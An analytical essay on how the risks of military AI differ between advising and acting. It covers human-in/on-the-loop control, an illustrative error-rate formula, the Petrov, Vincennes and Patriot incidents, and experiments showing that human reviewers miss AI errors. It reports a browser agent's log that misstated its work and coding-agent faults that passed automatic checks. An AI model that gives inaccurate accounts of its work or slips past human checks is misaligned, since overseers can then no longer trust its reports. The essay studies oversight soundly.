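# Military AI that acts and military AI that advises: how the risks differ

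## What separates advice from action

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgement, such as spotting vehicles in drone footage, ranking possible targets, steering a munition or probing a computer network. Some of these systems, called *decision support systems*, advise. They provide information, rank options or recommend actions, and a person makes the decision and carries it out. Other systems act, meaning they change something outside the software, for example by turning a camera towards a new place, detonating a warhead or deleting files on an enemy's server. Both kinds are used in the *kill chain* (the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result) and in *command and control* (the direction of forces, in which command sets the intent and control adjusts the execution).

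Advice seems safer than action because a person can catch the AI's mistakes before they hurt anyone, but how much protection this gives varies greatly. A reviewer with a few seconds for each recommendation may catch almost nothing, while an AI that acts alone may do little harm if people can easily correct its mistakes afterwards.

### Four stages of a task

The usual starting point is *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, in which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a task into four stages that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying out that action. They wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. The level of automation can differ from stage to stage, so a machine may gather information with no human help and have no part in carrying out the action.

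Suppose an artillery unit is watching a bridge. Drones and radars gather information. Analysis of a radar track and a video clip shows that three trucks are approaching. A person or program then chooses an action, perhaps to shell the trucks now rather than wait for them to stop, and a gun crew carries it out.

Software that recommends targets mainly does analysis. Its role in selection is limited to ranking targets or proposing a strike. A person selects the target, and other people carry out the attack with separate weapons.

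A drone that completes its own attack has nearly the opposite profile. An operator watches the video, judges what it shows and picks a vehicle, and the drone then flies the last stretch without further commands. The drone carries out the action but gathers and analyzes only the information it needs to keep its camera on the vehicle. A cyber agent, software that attacks or defends computers by working through a series of steps, can cover all four stages. It scans a network, works out which machine has a usable flaw, picks a way in, uses it, and scans again from its new position.

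Target selection is the stage that matters most in arguments about weapons. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares two existing weapons that home in on enemy radars. People launch the HARM, a homing missile, at a particular radar. The Harpy, a loitering munition, circles over a wide area and attacks a radar that it finds there. Both weapons carry out the attack automatically, but only the Harpy selects the target, and official definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on that difference. Whoever launches a Harpy has given *advance authorisation*, meaning approval beforehand for a class of actions, here attacks on radars in a certain area, so individual attacks need no further approval.

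### In, on and out of the loop

The four stages describe the work, and another set of terms describes the person's role while the machine does it. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) gives these terms in their simplest form. With a *human in the loop*, the machine stops at a *human checkpoint* and continues only if a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it. With a *human out of the loop*, the machine acts and nobody can intervene.

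CNAS applied these labels to tasks rather than to whole machines. A self-driving car brakes and changes lanes by itself, while its passenger chooses the destination. Similarly, the drone described above has a person in the loop for choosing the vehicle, but out of the loop for the attack if the radio link is lost. The labels also don't depend on how sophisticated the machine is, since even a simple landmine goes off with nobody in the loop.

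The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" can overstate how much control a person has. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, counted a weapon as fully autonomous even with a human on the loop if supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. Scharre, who set aside legal and moral questions to focus on safety, gave a similar warning. A steering wheel gives only the illusion of control to an inattentive passenger in an autonomous car traveling at highway speed in dense traffic. Even a human in the loop adds safety only if they have enough information to make an informed decision.

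### What makes a system an agent

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and uses tools that change something outside itself. A chatbot takes a prompt and returns text, which may be wrong or dangerous but has no further effect until a reader acts on it. Chatbots and many current agents are built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. They differ in what engineers build around the model.

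*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes how an AI agent works. An operator gives the system a goal, often in ordinary language and without a procedure for reaching it. The model plans a step and calls a tool, for example to query a database, run a search or execute code. It compares the result with the goal and, if it hasn't reached the goal, repeats the sequence, keeping a memory of the steps so far. In one of Davidovic's hypothetical cases, a commander says that a hostage is probably on one of several trucks and asks which one. A chatbot could offer a guess from whatever reports the commander pasted in. An agent could search the sensor data itself and find that three cameras had picked up a little blue matching the hostage's clothing. If the evidence was too weak, it could send another sensor to look without first asking the commander.

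There is no generally agreed definition of an AI agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires only that the system have tools it can use to take actions. The definition should also include a goal and repeated steps, because they change how errors behave. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out that each result becomes the input to the next step, so small variations accumulate and identical starting conditions can lead to quite different series of actions. Memory that persists between sessions also changes the system, so the one a unit runs today is not quite the one it tested last month. Richard and colleagues infer all this from how engineers build agents and from 240 documented testing practices; they ran no trials. If they are right,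 a measured error rate is less informative for an agent than for a program that labels photographs.

Agents also blur the line between the two uses of military AI, since an agent can serve as an adviser. In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, a system maintains the shared operational picture for a group of warships. It provides decision support because it gives officers information, but it chooses by itself which ships, aircraft and submarine sensors to query, and so determines what the officers will be able to see. A system like Davidovic's, which can also redirect the sensors, acts at the gathering stage and advises at the selection stage. Whether such a system "acts" therefore has to be judged separately for each stage.

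### Counting wrong effects

What, then, does a human checkpoint buy? Scharre's notion of *damage potential* supplies most of the logic. He means the damage that a failing system could do before its operator can correct it, and he traces it to the hazard of the task, the speed of engagements, the time between failure and corrective action, the amount of ammunition aboard and the weapon's geographic reach. Speed and time give the first two terms of a simple product. The other two terms stand for how often the system errs and how often the reviewer fails to notice:

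*expected wrong effects = actions per hour × hours until somebody stops the system × error rate × share of errors that the human checkpoint misses*

Different kinds of human control affect different terms. A human in the loop lowers the last term by rejecting some bad proposals, and usually lowers the first term too, because approval takes time. A human on the loop helps only by shortening the hours. The last term stays at 1 because nothing blocks the first wrong action. With nobody on the loop, the system keeps going until it finishes its task or runs out of ammunition.

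In an invented example, a system makes 200 proposals an hour, and 2% of them are wrong. A reviewer with a *review time* of three minutes gets through 20 an hour, catches half of the errors and never rejects a sound proposal. Multiplying the terms for one hour gives 20 × 1 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.2 wrong effects. If the system carries out every proposal without review, the product is 200 × 1 × 0.02 × 1, or 4. If the reviewer has to keep up with the system, each proposal gets 18 seconds. Assuming the reviewer catches only a tenth of the errors at that pace, the product is 200 × 1 × 0.02 × 0.9, or 3.6.

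| Invented example, over one hour | Proposals handled | Wrong effects | Correct actions | Wrong effects per 100 correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with 3 minutes each | 20 | 0.2 | 19.6 | 1.0 |
| Reviewer with 18 seconds each | 200 | 3.6 | 196 | 1.8 |
| No reviewer | 200 | 4 | 196 | 2.0 |

A system that acts alone makes 20 times as many errors per hour as one whose output is carefully reviewed, but only about twice as many per correct action. It acts 10 times as often, and it makes twice as many errors per action because no reviewer catches them. Counting errors per correct action cancels out the difference in volume.

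Whether to count errors per hour or per correct action depends on whether the amount of work is fixed. If a force has a list of 196 real targets and will stop when it has struck them all, careful review takes ten hours and lets through 2 errors, while working without review takes one hour and lets through 4. A commander might have sound reasons to accept two more errors for that speed. But if there is no fixed list, and a force able to act ten times as often finds ten times as much to act on, the people being struck face twenty times as many wrong strikes per hour. Errors per correct action would only double, so the hourly figure is the right one to use in that case.

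The hourly figure also matters because error rates do not stay at 2%. If a faulty software update or an enemy's decoys pushed the rate in the same invented example to 50%, the system working alone would carry out 50 actions in a quarter of an hour, 25 of them wrong. In that time, the careful reviewer would see five proposals and let through one or two bad ones. The gap in errors per correct action would still be twofold, as it was before the failure, so that measure does not show the difference between 25 wrong strikes and one or two.

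The reviewer has also rejected about a quarter of the proposals, compared with the usual one in a hundred, and so has good reason to switch the system off. The human checkpoint therefore filters individual proposals and also shortens the *time to stop*, the time between a system's first wrong action and somebody halting it. Scharre's main argument for a human in the loop is that a person who fails to prevent the first error still limits the damage, as a fail-safe does. He adds that a flaw in one system is probably present in every identical copy. The first term of the product should therefore count the actions of the whole fleet.

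The label "decision support" can mislead when the reviewer is rushed. In this example, nothing happens without the reviewer's approval, yet the result is only a tenth better than with no reviewer at all. The numbers here are invented, and how steeply the catch rate falls as review time shrinks would have to be measured. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can also lower the catch rate, even when the reviewer has plenty of time.

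The formula treats errors as independent and the catch rate as constant, but a skilful enemy would try to produce the errors that reviewers miss. It also counts only wrong actions, so a force that does nothing gets a perfect score. In the invented example, the careful reviewer leaves 180 proposals an hour unexamined, and about 176 of them are sound. The force loses some opportunities if those proposals concern trucks on a bridge, but people die if they concern incoming rockets. CNAS reported in 2015 that at least 30 countries already had defensive systems with a supervised automatic mode for attacks of this sort, which would be too fast and numerous for human operators to handle.

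### Whether an effect can be undone

The formula gives a wrong strike and a wrong database entry the same weight. Two of the things it leaves out are the size of the harm, which Scharre's term for hazard covers, and *reversibility*, which is whether, how fast and with how much effort somebody can undo the effect. The size of a harm doesn't determine whether it can be reversed. Shutting down a hospital's computers for an hour is a grave act that technicians may be able to reverse, while a shot that kills one person is final.

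Whether a human on the loop can adequately replace a human in the loop depends largely on whether the system's effects are reversible. A supervisor who can only interrupt the system learns of an error after its first wrong effect. If that effect is reversible, the loss is the time it takes to undo it. If it is a detonation, interrupting the system can only prevent the next one.

Civilian use of AI agents is at the reversible end of the range. In the Anthropic study, new users of the company's coding agent let it run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving to supervising, which is reasonable in programming because one can usually restore yesterday's version of a file. Across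 Anthropic's wider business traffic, 73% of individual tool uses appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, typically an email to a customer.

Those shares come from one company, whose own model did the classifying, and nearly half of the activity was software engineering. They therefore can't be used to estimate the shares on a battlefield. Even 0.8% of the nearly one million tool uses in Anthropic's sample is about 8,000 irreversible actions.

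A strike that an officer approved on bad advice is as final as one that a machine launched alone. A recommendation, though, can be withdrawn until somebody carries it out, so checking it again takes only time. Many military actions are partly reversible. An agent that wrongly sends a drone away from a bridge it was watching can send it back within minutes, but nobody will have seen what crossed in the meantime. If an agent wrongly changes forty settings on a friendly network, technicians can repair the damage using its record of each change. Without that record, they must first find out what it did, and the network may stay down while they look.

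## Missile warning and air defence: three decisions in 1983, 1988 and 2003

Air defence crews make irreversible decisions within minutes, and they were sharing those decisions with machines decades before LLMs existed. Engineers wrote the rules for the software in these cases by hand, whereas today's AI models learn from data, but crews already had to decide how much to leave to the machine. In 1983 a Soviet officer rejected a computer's report of an attack. In 1988 an American crew shot down an airliner that its own system was tracking correctly. In 2003 American batteries fired at friendly aircraft after their software reported incoming missiles.

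### Five missiles on a Soviet screen

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Oko's satellites watched American missile fields for the heat of rocket engines. More alarms followed until the system showed five missiles. As Scharre recounts in *Army of None*, his book on autonomous weapons, the Soviet Union was on alert for retaliation because its forces had shot down a commercial airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

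The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, but he had no authority to launch anything. A missile from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, so each minute he spent checking left the Soviet leadership a minute less to respond. Petrov reported a false alarm. He later explained that he had expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, that the satellite system was new, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The usual explanation for the alarm is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds looked like rocket exhaust to the satellites' sensors.

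Oko's computers could check only whether a flash resembled a launch, while Petrov could also consider why anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. His reasoning could still have been wrong, since an attack might have begun with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command posts, and he later put his odds of being right at about even. This account comes largely from interviews he gave after the Soviet Union collapsed, so nobody can reconstruct his decision second by second.

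If the computer had made the decision and Petrov had only advised, the computer would have reported the alarm to the General Staff as a confirmed attack. That alone would not have started a war, since Soviet leaders would still have had to order retaliation. The ground radars would also have continued to show no missiles, but the leaders would probably have known less than Petrov did about Oko's faults. The false alarm would have led directly to a nuclear strike only if the system had been able to launch Soviet missiles by itself.

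### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

The USS Vincennes was an American cruiser with Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missile controls. On the morning of 3 July 1988 it was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. About seven minutes later the Vincennes shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

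The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares the data Aegis recorded on tape at each moment with what the crew remembered. Times are GMT and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New track over the Bandar Abbas runway, 47 miles away, at 900 feet, with a civilian code | An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
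| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only a civilian code | An operator reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet, climbing | The captain holds fire at 20 miles; some operators recall a descent |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, climbing | The officer advising the captain hears repeated reports of falling altitude |
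| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, 380 knots | The captain turns the firing key; an operator recalls 7,800 feet and 445 knots |

Aegis could not identify aircraft types, as Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review of the inquiry. The crew got the F-14 label from *identification friend or foe* (IFF), in which a radio on an aircraft answers an electronic challenge with a code. Flight 655 was sending a civilian code, but one operator's separate display briefly showed a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had set the display to the area around the airfield, and it did not follow the airliner unless he moved it by hand, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Crew members then passed on the F-14 label by voice, and one attached it to the track on a large shared screen.

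The crew had chances to correct the mistake. They checked a timetable of commercial flights, but the airliner had taken off 27 minutes late. They called it repeatedly on the emergency radio frequencies and got no answer. One officer stood up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers also had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited because the ship had detected no fighter radar.

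Rogers had little time to weigh any of this. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire, and he heard of a possible threat only about four minutes before he fired. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, with the gun battle still going on. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and the ship had turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, throwing books and loose equipment off the desks.

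The report that the aircraft was diving is the hardest part to explain. Fogarty's investigators found that the petty officer who kept announcing the dive had a console that would have shown the altitude rising. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a crew that expects an attack may misread data that do not fit. The officer advising Rogers had the same figures on his own console and did not check them. He testified that he trusted people he had worked with and had no reason to doubt them.

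In a second explanation, the software is more to blame. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474. The frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft as 4131, and Aegis merged the two records under 4131. The number 4474 was then reassigned to a US Navy jet far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

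Fogarty's timeline gives this some support. At 06:52 an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds and got data on an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. That is close to the 445 and 450 knots that two crew members remembered for the airliner, which Aegis tracked at about 380. The mix-up may not explain everything, since another operator remembered reading a low altitude on the airliner's correct track. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents, includes the Vincennes among its four cases. Human error and bad design are hard to separate here, because somebody had to call up the wrong number, but the system had reused a number that the crew still had in mind.

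Crowe and Crist disagreed about whether the false report of a dive mattered. Crowe thought it probably was not decisive, because the aircraft was approaching, silent and from a military airfield, and could have attacked from its true height. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crist's view seems stronger, because Rogers had already waited once when a piece of evidence was missing, and a correct report that the aircraft was climbing might have led him to wait again.

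An automatic system deciding from speed, climb and IFF code would probably not have fired on Flight 655. One Aegis rule that morning automatically marked certain unidentified aircraft as assumed enemies, but only at speeds between 1,150 and 2,200 knots, far faster than the airliner was flying. No target triggered any of the system's alerts during the engagement. An automatic system might still have fired if its rules had treated the operator's "assumed enemy" label as sufficient. It would also have failed to fire on an attacker that flew like an airliner. Crowe noted that an attacking pilot could use a civilian code as camouflage, and that Iranian fighters threatening US ships that April had sent no code at all.

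Using different equipment, the captain of the Sides, David Carlson, saw a steady climb and no fighter emissions, and correctly judged the contact to be an airliner. He kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes, with Aegis, had the better picture. Aegis did have better data, but the Vincennes's crew misread it.

### Automatic modes in air defence

The Vincennes's working close-in gun, which can track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, was set to "auto" with a "hold fire" command in force. The crew had automated the whole engagement sequence but blocked the firing step. American Patriot batteries relied on a similar arrangement in 2003.

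Patriot is a ground-based system that defends against aircraft and missiles. Its radar finds an object, its software classifies it, and its launchers fire interceptors. In semi-automatic mode, the operator is in the loop and must approve each engagement. In automatic mode, the operator is on the loop, and the system engages targets unless the operator intervenes. The crew can also abort an interceptor in flight, so a launch remains reversible for a short time.

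Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). One of the contractor's engineers told him that the company had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There was little danger of hitting a friendly aircraft there, and firing too late would have done enormous harm. Patriot worked lower down, among friendly aircraft, where it was much easier to misclassify an object.

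An operator who had turned on the automatic mode also had few ways to influence an engagement short of stopping it. The Army at first told crews not to use the mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to it to engage Iraqi Scuds, because ballistic missiles arrive so fast that a person has too little time to manage each step.

Hawley says that the Army came home too confident. It cut training, used less experienced crews and encouraged them to trust the system. He had warned against this in a 1992 paper. More broadly, he argued that a supervised system becomes fully automatic in practice when its crew is badly trained. He also doubted that even good training could make people reliable at watching a machine for hours and then intervening in seconds. Laboratory experiments on supervisors support this doubt.

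### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and received no reply. The crew, who had about one minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen.

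The inquiry summary, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), traces the error through several failures that lined up:

- The classification rules covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The inquiry board thought that engineers should have fitted them much more tightly to the weapons Iraq had.
- The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that gave the aircrew no warning.
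- The battery could challenge aircraft in the encrypted IFF mode but did not have the codes for the simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

A human in the loop added little protection under these conditions. Almost all the crew's evidence of an attack came from the system that had made the mistake, and nobody nearby could contradict it. The board thought a better view of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. It also found that a delay would probably have prevented the launch, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But a crew facing a real anti-radiation missile could not safely have waited, and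 the Army had trained these crews to engage early.

If the machine had held the final decision, it would almost certainly have fired on the same classification. According to the British summary, the crew decided to launch. Hawley's account suggests that Patriot units were already using automatic mode by then, so the public evidence leaves some doubt about whether the crew or the system started this launch. The doubt makes little difference to the outcome, because the crew had followed rules that gave it little reason to overrule the software.

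### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they kept the batteries in automatic mode rather than switching them to semi-automatic, and told units to put their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April 2003 a Patriot radar showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, who controlled the battalion's engagements from its headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare them. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the reported missile but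 found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor shot it down, killing the pilot.

An order meant only to prepare a launcher could start an attack because of where commanders had put the human checkpoint. The battery would fire automatically if it was in automatic mode, its software had classified a track as a ballistic missile, and a launcher was at ready. It was already in automatic mode, and the software had classified a false track as a ballistic missile, so the order to bring a launcher to ready had become the approval to fire. In semi-automatic mode, someone would still have had to decide whether to fire after the same order.

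The tactical director had therefore authorised firing in advance without meaning to. The order applied to launchers and named no target, but it allowed the system to engage anything it had classified as a ballistic missile. Hawley leaves open whether the officer did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. In either case, the order's effect depended on a setting in another unit, so the officer could not rely on its usual meaning.

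This account is credible, though Hawley is the only source here for the order itself. He was well placed to know, because the Army had asked his laboratory to study what went wrong with Patriot in the war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, confirms that a Patriot battery fired after classifying a friendly aircraft as an attacking ballistic missile and that the operating protocol was largely automatic. Its public summary does not mention the order and cautions that there was often too little data to determine exact causes.

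Hawley does not say how many seconds the crew had before the launch. The crew could still have aborted the interceptor during its flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley disagreed. He thought that the board was judging with hindsight and that the launch crew probably did not know it was shooting at an aircraft. If he is right, the abort option was of little use, because nobody had a reason to doubt the track.

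The battery could still have fired if a person had held the final decision. A crew that trusted the software might have approved firing on the false track, as the crew that shot down the Tornado seems to have done. But somebody would have had to choose to fire, which would have given the crew a moment to question the radar. The tactical director's order would also have had only its intended effect.

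### What the services changed

The reforms after the Vincennes were inexpensive. They left the decision with the captain and tried to give him better information, because correct data had failed to reach him. The large shared screens could not show altitude in real time, so the crew had to read successive numbers on a small console to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Crowe recommended studying a simple "ascending" or "descending" label for the large screen, and a way to separate vital information from the rest. Crist committed to correcting the instruction that labelled every flight out of Iran as an assumed enemy. He also suggested testing how crews performed under extreme stress.

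Britain's changes after the Tornado was shot down concerned the aircraft as well as the battery. The inquiry board asked for more work on how the IFF equipment failed, and the senior officer who reviewed its findings added a test of every aircraft's IFF after take-off and a cockpit warning for all types of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board recommended that the United States fix its encrypted IFF, which had also performed poorly in training exercises, connect air defence systems more closely, and adopt a Patriot protocol that gave operators more control.

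After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force immediately barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from Air Force controllers. This put a person back in the loop, but approval was often too slow, because a ballistic missile could arrive before the controllers replied. Hawley says that the change effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles that needed stopping, so the effect of the delay was never tested. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

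The Army also added oversight to the chain of decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley found that training had not grown much longer, and that operators still moved on before they became expert. In later tests of new Patriot software, crews made the same kinds of mistakes as in 2003, especially when events did not follow the script. He saw little value in the requirement for "positive human control", because nobody had clearly defined it and simply having someone at the console could satisfy it. American policy still exempts some supervised defensive weapons from the special review it requires for other autonomous weapons.

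### Engagements that nobody investigates

These incidents are famous because something went badly wrong or nearly did. Most automatic engagements are less well documented in public. In 2003 Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, with no damage or deaths from those missiles. Its public summary covers all nine engagements in a few sentences, whereas several services and two countries investigated the two aircraft losses.

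Patriot engaged nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 18% of its eleven engagements were wrong. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same period, so Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft about once in every 20,000 sorties. Because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, even very rare misclassifications can account for a large share of engagements.

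Holding fire can also be a mistake, one that a count of wrongful shootdowns does not include. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the ship never fired back. The US then revised its rules to stress that captains did not have to wait for an attack before defending themselves. Captain Will Rogers was operating under those rules when his ship, the USS Vincennes, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988.

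The evidence about these decisions also depends on which ones a machine happened to record. *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Crowe's first public account of Flight 655 described an aircraft diving at high speed outside its normal corridor. The Aegis tapes contradicted him. Without them, the crew's mistaken memories might have remained the official version. No comparable public record exists for Petrov's decision, or for false alarms that other officers may have dismissed but never discussed in interviews.

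For these reasons, three events cannot show whether people or machines make fewer mistakes in air defence. They also cannot show what would have happened with the roles reversed, since nobody has tested a crew and an automatic system on the same radar track under the same pressure. A fair comparison would need records of every engagement, including those that crews aborted or declined. Some of the Patriot data may be in the Defense Science Board's full report, which was classified when the summary came out.

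## Experiments on people who check a machine's advice

Each of the air defence cases involved one crew, under conditions that nobody can recreate. In a laboratory, researchers can give many people the same faulty machine and count how many notice the fault. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 such experiments, with tasks including process control, piloting drones and air traffic control.

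Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work within one of the four stages described earlier or if it reached a later stage. The experiments measured success in different units, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each one by degree of automation and by result. They calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. A tau of +1 means that the result rose with every increase in automation, −1 that it fell every time, and 0 that there was no overall upward or downward trend.

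| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and a person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation usually improved performance while the automation worked and worsened it once a person had to do the job by hand. It also tended to reduce workload, though this result was only borderline statistically significant. Five experiments found that automation reduced situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what is about to happen. Four found no effect and two found a gain.

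The damage was greatest where systems crossed the line from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of that line, the tau for routine performance rose to +0.68, and the tau for performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The researchers suggest that choosing actions keeps people familiar with the situation, and that they lose this familiarity when they no longer choose.

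The tau of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it seems to come from only two of the six experiments. The others did not measure performance after a breakdown. Tau also measures how consistently performance fell, not how far.

If the finding holds, human approval may lose some of its value as a safeguard even when a decision support system only proposes a strike, because proposing a strike already involves selecting an action. This is an inference, since these experiments tested people who had to take over from a system that had stopped working. An officer who receives a plausible but wrong recommendation may have no sign that anything has failed.

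### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how people respond to advice that may be wrong. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

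After answering, a participant usually received a recommendation and could switch answers. The survey randomly varied whether it attributed the advice to an AI or a human analyst, whether it described that adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right. These combinations made eight conditions, and in a ninth the participant got no advice.

People switched in 23% of the trials with advice. After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching depended on a person's AI background, an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% in the middle and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do, while people who know more understand its limits.

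Switching is a poor measure of automation bias, however, because switching to correct advice is sensible. A better measure is how often people ended up with the right answer when the advice disagreed with them. Among participants who had done badly during practice, this rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. That supports the idea that knowledge of AI helps, at least for people who struggle with the task.

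Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier trials and the civilians in 9.0%. These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because the totals include trials in which the advice was right. The researchers then looked only at wrong advice, adjusted for factors such as age and practice scores, and estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

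Both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which the researchers call algorithm aversion. This figure is doubtful. The researchers say they selected trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but they report 516 such trials for the cadets, who received AI advice of any kind in only about 520 easier trials. If they counted nearly all of those, many of the "rejections" came from people whose first answer was already right.

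### Checking an agent's work

A supervisor has more to check in an AI agent's work than in a single label on an aircraft. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a fault that made the automatic checks fail in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent fault, which passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

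Participants fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 tasks and missed it in the other 61%, even though they could decide for themselves when to move on. After 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The share of silent faults fixed rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who seldom did.

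Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an agent that works through a web browser. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm used it for errands such as ordering a pizza and comparing the prices of aquarium tickets. The agent was wrong in 16 of the 31 attempts that reached an answer. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, though the cart held only two. The crew that shot down the Tornado had also relied on what the machine reported.

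Supervisors may also stop paying close attention when an agent asks for permission too often, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls "approval fatigue". As described earlier, experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent approved fewer individual steps and interrupted more often. Top users let the agent work for more than forty minutes at a time, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. These figures don't measure the errors that users missed, so they can't show whether interrupting works better than approving.

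### Wrong approvals, missed events and slow takeovers

People often use "automation bias" for two failures. One is approving a wrong recommendation, as some of the cadets did. The other is missing something because the machine did not flag it. The programmers who passed a silent fault did both, approving bad code partly because the checks had raised no alarm. Taking over too slowly from a machine that has failed is a separate problem, closer to what the meta-analysis measured.

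| Failure | If the system only advises | If the system also acts |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a wrong recommendation | Somebody carries out bad advice | The system carries out a bad step that somebody approved |
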